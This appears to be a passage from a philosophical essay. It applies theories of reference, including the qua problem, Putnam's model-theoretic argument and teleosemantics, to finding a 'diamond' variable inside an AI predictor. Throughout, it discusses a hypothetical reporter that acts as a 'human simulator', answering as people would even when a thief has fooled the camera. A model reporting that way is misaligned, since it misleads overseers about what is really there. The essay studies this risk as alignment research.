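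This proposal is about familiar words, but Devitt and Porter's own experiments used one invented example and so didn't test it. They point out that Genone and Lombrozo's study also used an unfamiliar word, so its finding that natural and nominal kinds did not differ may not count against the proposal. Devitt and Porter recommend testing familiar words in realistic situations, without assuming that all the words work the same way.

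If they are right, the five-step procedure suits only some words. If the engineer ran it on "predator" with lions, wolves and hawks as samples, she would look for an underlying nature they share and might end up with a variable that excludes spiders. "Thief" is similar, since thieves have little in common except that they steal. For such words she needs a description of what the thing does, and causal contact with samples adds nothing. She has to decide which sort of word she is dealing with before she starts, and she can't use the causal test or the sortal to decide.

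She may also have to reconsider whom to ask. The procedure traced the owner's word back to miners and jewellers, on the assumption that he had borrowed it from them. Devitt and Porter now think that ordinary speakers borrow from scientists less than the causal theory predicts, and that what their words refer to may depend on their own practical interests. This may make little difference for "diamond", because people who pay for a diamond want a real one. The closest comparison in the experiments by Tobia and colleagues is "gold". Only 6 per cent said that the lookalike was simply gold, compared with 21 per cent for water and for tigers.

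The right rule can also change over time. Before the twentieth century, English speakers counted whales as fish. Devitt and Porter suggest that a word may start out descriptive and become hybrid as science influences ordinary speech, and that during the change there may be no fact about which meaning it has. A reporter built to track what one generation means by "diamond" might therefore need revising for the next.

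If "diamond" has two readings now, some questions have two correct answers. On the deep reading, the word applies to whatever has the carbon lattice, and on the surface reading, to whatever looks and feels like a diamond:

| What is on the pedestal | Surface reading | Deep reading |
|---|---|---|
| The original stone | Yes | Yes |
| A perfect imitation | Yes | No |
| The stone, ground to powder | No | Yes |
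| Nothing, while the camera shows a recording | No | No |

The second and third rows are the difficult ones. On the ambiguity theory, "yes" and "no" are both correct answers to the owner's question. On the experimenters' hybrid theory, there may be no fact about which answer is correct. In both cases, the reporter can answer that the object looks and feels like a diamond but isn't made of carbon. This is more useful than answering "unclear", as a reporter would if it waited for all its candidates to agree, but it requires the engineer to have kept a separate variable for each reading.

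The last row matters more for safety. Both readings are about the thing on the pedestal, so if the pedestal is empty, both answers are "no", whatever the camera shows. Even if the experiments proved that "diamond" is ambiguous, the human simulator's answer would not be correct on either reading.

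## What fixes the meaning of the description itself?

An engineer who replaces "a kind of stone that fire cannot burn" with "a kind of crystal" has a better sortal, but its words still need referents. On the hybrid theory, a person who looks at an echidna and thinks "that animal species" names echidnas only if "animal species" already refers to animal species. Reinikainen asks how the phrase came to do so. Nobody could have grounded it by naming a particular species, because that would already have required the phrase. People must have grounded it separately. But whatever they were in contact with at the time also belonged to many other classes, so they would have needed a further description, such as "a kind of living thing", to exclude those, and that description would need a referent too.

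Philosophers call such a series a regress, because each answer raises the same question again. A trivial description such as "thing" would end it, but "thing" excludes nothing, so it can't settle what the next description refers to. Stanford and Kitcher's version of the theory has the same difficulty. On their account, speakers can name gold without thinking of it as a metal, but they have to describe it as malleable, and something has to fix what "malleable" refers to. Reinikainen calls the regress a difficult puzzle that defenders of the hybrid theory may or may not be able to solve.

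### "Dog" before "animal"

He supports the point with evidence about children, who learn "dog" before "animal" and "car" before "vehicle". This doesn't seem to be only because adults talk more about cars than about vehicles. Reinikainen quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom, who says that children also find it more natural to put a new object into a basic kind such as dogs than into a wider one. If early humans resembled children in this respect, the first speakers could refer to the kinds around them before they could group those kinds into wider categories. Reinikainen admits that this is the less secure part of his argument, because nobody knows how language began.

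The evidence counts most against a theory on which the grounder needs the word "animal". Devitt and Sterelny require only a thought, which the grounder need not be aware of, and a child might well treat dogs differently from cars before she knows a wider word for either. But then the hybrid theorist has to explain why that unspoken thought is about animals and not about things that move or things with faces, so the regress would concern thoughts instead of words.

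### Finding the machine's animals

Suppose the vault's owner also keeps a guard dog and asks whether it is still there. The engineer has found several variables that, according to the model, caused people to say "dog", and she wants to discard any that do not represent a kind of animal. For a program to do this, it needs the predictor's own variable for animals. She could look for that variable with the same five steps, collecting occasions when people called something an animal and then applying a sortal. But the sortal for "animal" might be "a kind of living thing", so she would first need the variable for living things. Locating each concept this way requires having already located a wider one, and the widest, "thing", would not filter anything out.

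She can stop the regress by using her own understanding of what an animal is to judge each variable. That may be good enough for one vault, but the theory doesn't explain how to recognise an animal in the machine's terms, and she can't check every variable in a large network.

Müller argues that a computer could not solve the problem on its own either. If its symbols have meaning from the start, something other than its computations must have supplied that meaning. If they have none, the computer has no interests, attention or desires with which to pick a symbol's referent. He concludes that any meaning would have to be built in. This is a problem for theories that treat the human mind as a computer, but less of one for the engineer, who has desires of her own and only needs the variables to mean something to her.

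One of Müller's examples is more worrying for her. An XOR gate is a set of switches that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. An observer can interpret it as computing "one or the other, but not both" or as adding two binary digits without carrying. Both interpretations fit everything the gate does.

### Interpretations that make every answer true

Logicians have a precise way to state the difficulty. An interpretation assigns something to each expression of a language: an object to each name, a set of objects to each general term, and a set of ordered pairs to each relation. Training a reporter on people's answers then amounts to searching for an interpretation of the predictor's network under which those answers are true. Suppose that the network contains three items, *a*, *b* and *c*, which stand for the diamond, the lamp and the pedestal, and that the labellers accept four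 sentences:

- The diamond is on the pedestal.
- The lamp is not on the pedestal.
- The diamond is a mineral.
- The lamp is not a mineral.

Here are two interpretations:

| Expression | Intended interpretation | Scrambled interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | *a* | *b* |
| "the lamp" | *b* | *c* |
| "the pedestal" | *c* | *a* |
| "is a mineral" | *a* only | *b* only |
| "is on" | the pair (*a*, *c*) | the pair (*b*, *a*) |

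All four sentences are true under both, although the scrambled one assigns "the diamond" to the machine's representation of the lamp. The last two sentences contain the sortal, and they don't help, because the scrambled interpretation also changes what "mineral" applies to. The same trick works for any sentences whatever. If π is a way of rearranging the items, and *I* is an interpretation, then for every sentence *φ*:

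*φ* is true under *I* if and only if *φ* is true under *I* rearranged by π

Three named items allow 6 arrangements, and ten allow 3,628,800. Adding a sentence never removes any of them.

In practice, training constrains the interpretation more than this. A reporter has to interpret the network in many scenes, and a fixed, scrambled assignment that fits one scene will usually fail in another, unless two parts of the network have nearly the same structure. A complexity penalty also counts against arbitrary assignments.

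But a reporter need not keep to one interpretation. It could learn to predict a person's answer and then construct an interpretation that makes that answer true. Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic has such an interpretation. This reporter would translate the network faithfully under the interpretations it constructed, yet give the same answers as a human simulator.

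### Putnam's argument and Lewis's reply

Putnam used the same fact in his model-theoretic argument against theories of reference in general. David Chalmers's *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality* describes David Lewis's interpretation of it as an argument against global descriptivism, the view that every word outside logic gets its referent from a description. If global descriptivism were true, we could restate our whole theory of the world in logical vocabulary, as the claim that some things stand in some relations with a certain pattern. Any world with the right number of things satisfies that claim in countless ways.

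Unlike global descriptivism, the hybrid theory also requires causal contact. Putnam replied to additions of this kind that they are "just more theory". If we add that "diamond" refers to whatever caused jewellers to use the word, we have added another sentence to the theory, and an interpretation can change what "caused" refers to as easily as what "mineral" refers to.

Lewis replied that a constraint can fix reference because it is true, not because anyone accepts it. Writing the constraint down as a sentence doesn't change this. If causal contact determines what "diamond" refers to, it does so even for speakers who have no opinions about causes.

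This reply distinguishes two ways of applying the hybrid theory to a machine. If the engineer adds "Diamonds are a kind of mineral" to the reporter's training answers, scrambled interpretations can satisfy that sentence too. If she instead changes a variable in the network and watches the predicted video change, the result depends on how the network works, not on anyone's preferred interpretation. Putnam's argument therefore affects the sortal "mineral", unless she can apply it in some similar way, but not the causal test, as long as she actually performs it.

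Lewis proposed naturalness as the constraint instead of causation, which he thought matters only because speakers take it to matter. The most natural things are the fundamental ones of physics, and the harder something else is to define in terms of them, the less natural it is. Among candidates that fit our beliefs equally well, a word refers to the most natural one. On this view, "gold" refers to the element and not to everything that is either gold or fool's gold.

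Chalmers objects that speakers who know the facts choose the element themselves, so naturalness seems to matter only because they care about it. If naturalness could overrule their considered judgement, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. He thinks causal theories have the same problem. In the vault, the complexity penalty is the nearest thing to naturalness, and it could likewise favour a simple translation that nobody would accept on reflection.

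Still, Chalmers agrees that something besides description must fix the reference of some words. On a view called local descriptivism, these might be only a few primitive words, and descriptions built from them could fix the rest, which would end the regress. His candidates for fixing the primitive words are acquaintance (direct awareness of things such as colours in experience) and inferential role (the part a word plays in reasoning). Engineers can look for a pattern of inference in a network, but they have no accepted way to look for acquaintance.

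### Perception and biological function

Devitt and Sterelny saw that some basic words must refer without a description, but Papic points out that they did not specify how those words would avoid the qua problem. They did suggest that someone who perceives a rabbit is in a state whose biological function is to represent rabbits, so a word she grounds through that state refers to rabbits, not to mammals or vertebrates. Jutronić considers this suggestion the most promising. Sterelny gave colour vision as an example in 1990. The light from a red surface varies, but the visual system compensates, so its function is to track the colour of surfaces, not a particular shade or intensity.

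Karen Neander worked out a more exact version in 2017. For a perceptual state *R* and a feature of the environment *C*:

*R* has the content "there's *C*" if and only if the system has the function of producing *R* in response to *C*, in virtue of its being *C*

On this definition, a frog's perceptual state can mean "there's something small, dark and moving" rather than "there's a fly". Neander's answer to the distality problem is that the frog responds to light as a means of responding to small moving things, and not the other way round, so its state is about the things and not the light.

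Neander restricts her theory to perception that doesn't involve concepts, and calls the step from there to human thought the "ramping-up problem". She suggests that the mind might average the shapes of many cows or many cats, which suits the basic categories people learn most easily. This fits the evidence about children, but it is awkward for the hybrid theory, because if perception can supply "dog" directly, people don't need the thought "animal" to ground the word. A sortal would still be useful for "diamond", because natural selection presumably gave people no perceptual state with the function of representing diamonds.

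In a machine, training could take the place of natural selection, since it keeps the changes that improve the network's performance. But training rewards the predictor for predicting the video accurately. If one of its variables tracks the diamond only as a means of predicting the image, Neander's rule seems to imply that the variable is about the image. To make the variable about the diamond, an engineer would need to reward the network for tracking the diamond itself, and she can't do that in scenes where she doesn't know where the diamond is.

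Papic rejects causal and function-based theories. One of her examples, from Fred Dretske, concerns bacteria that use the Earth's magnetic field to swim away from oxygen-rich water, which is toxic to them. If someone moves a bacterium from the southern hemisphere to the northern, it swims to its death. It appears to have misrepresented where the safe water was. But if the function of its receptors is only to indicate the direction of the magnetic field, it made no mistake. Evolutionary history doesn't settle whether their function is to indicate the direction of the field or the location of safe water.

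She also thinks these theories misdescribe rational behaviour. Suppose a creature that avoids apples with holes sees one, later sees the same apple from its undamaged side, and tries to eat it. If both beliefs are simply about that apple, the creature has contradicted itself, even though it reasoned well from what it could see.

Papic also borrows an argument from Robert Cummins that leads back to the regress. Detecting cats reliably requires knowing what cats look like, and that already requires the concept of a cat. Robert Rupert replied that some of this knowledge might be innate, but Papic answers that its content would then need explaining.

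She concludes that no theory she examined explains how representations get determinate content, though she doesn't think she has shown that none could. She prefers to stop expecting one notion of content to do so many jobs. The engineer can agree, because she needs only one of those jobs done. A reporter has to read a variable that tracks the stone, whether or not that variable also explains how the predictor reasons. The engineer can also tolerate some indeterminacy, as long as the remaining candidates agree in the scenes that matter.

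### A question for psychology

Devitt, who had "struggled mightily" with the qua problem, wrote in 2002 that it was perhaps "more for psychology than philosophy". By 2015 he no longer regarded it as fundamentally a philosophical problem. Maddy had defended a similar attitude in 1984, arguing that if the question is whether reference is determinate, science, rather than conceptual analysis, can explain how this is possible.

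Changing the discipline doesn't remove the regress, but it changes what would count as ending it. A psychologist can accept as a fact that children sort animals by basic kind, and investigate the mechanism. The corresponding discipline for a machine is interpretability. Researchers would have to discover which categories the predictor forms without help and whether they match the ones people start from. If they don't match, human psychology would explain what jewellers mean by "a kind of stone" without helping anyone find that category in the network.

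### What other speakers would accept

Martin Kusch used the description in the hybrid theory to defend a more general scepticism about meaning. He was building on Kripke's discussion of Wittgenstein, in which a sceptic suggests that a person who has always used "plus" for sums of small numbers really meant "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise

If the person has never added numbers that large, his past answers fit both meanings. Kusch's sceptic raises the same doubt about names. Perhaps "Kripke" refers to Kripnam, who is Kripke before 2006 and Putnam afterwards. A causal theorist will say that Putnam had nothing to do with the baptism. A hybrid theorist will add that the namer was thinking of an individual. The sceptic replies that by "individual" the namer meant "quindividual", a word for something made up of stages of two people's lives. The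 theorist needs the description to solve the qua problem, but it gives the sceptic another word to reinterpret.

*The Qua-Problem and Meaning Scepticism* (Douglas 2018) appeals to assertability conditions, the circumstances in which other speakers will accept what someone says. These conditions restrict how people use words, and they depend partly on a word's causal history. If Sam's parents had named him Bob, people would now accept "Bob" as his name and reject "Sam". The words in a grounder's description also have causal histories. Nobody would accept "individual" for something that was Kripke until 2006 and Putnam afterwards, so the grounder can't have been using the word that way.

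Jutronić objects that this concerns borrowing rather than grounding, because a community's later reactions can't explain how a word's first use referred to anything. She is right about the first speakers, and Douglas still hasn't explained how the series began. The objection matters less for the jewellers, who describe diamonds in words people have used for centuries.

For a machine, the nearest thing to assertability conditions is the set of labels, which record what people accept when they watch a video. People also accept "the diamond is there" when a thief has fooled the camera, so these conditions would favour the human simulator. Douglas's idea works better if the engineer tells people the facts first. Causal history could not rule out the contrived variable that follows the carbon lattice only until the last labelled scene, but jewellers who knew the facts would reject it. However,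 the engineer has to know what a variable represents before she can describe it to them.

### A few broad categories

None of these stopping points explains how the first descriptions got their referents, so the regress is a serious objection to the hybrid theory as a complete explanation of reference. An engineer doesn't need a complete explanation, because she can start from the categories people already have. A few of these, such as "animal", "material object" and "substance", would serve for thousands of narrower words. If she could locate those few in the network, she would not have to begin the procedure again for each word, but a mistake about "animal" would affect every word that depended on it.

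Samples and foils for broad categories are plentiful and varied, which makes these categories easier to locate. But they may also be harder to locate, because a predictor might distinguish dogs from cats and hawks without a variable for animals in general. If the engineer made one by combining the predictor's variables for particular species, it would leave out any animal whose species she had not included.

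The category that matters most in the vault is the one that excludes the camera image, and the engineer may be able to apply it without words. Suppose the thief plays a recording to the camera, and the recording stops after he leaves. The predicted video will then show an empty pedestal. A variable that changes when he takes the stone, and that causes this later prediction, tracks something in the room. To use this test, the engineer needs to know what the actions and the video mean, which she does, but she doesn't need the predictor's variable for "material object". She has applied part of the sortal as a test on the network, which is the kind of constraint that Lewis's reply allows.

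Her test works only if the theft eventually becomes visible, and it can't distinguish a diamond from a good imitation. It also has no obvious counterpart for some other categories. If the owner asks whether a guard intends to rob him, the engineer needs to know which of the predictor's variables represent mental states, and she can't find out by watching what happens when a recording stops. A variable for the guard's intention and one for the robbery he is about to commit might cause the same predicted video.
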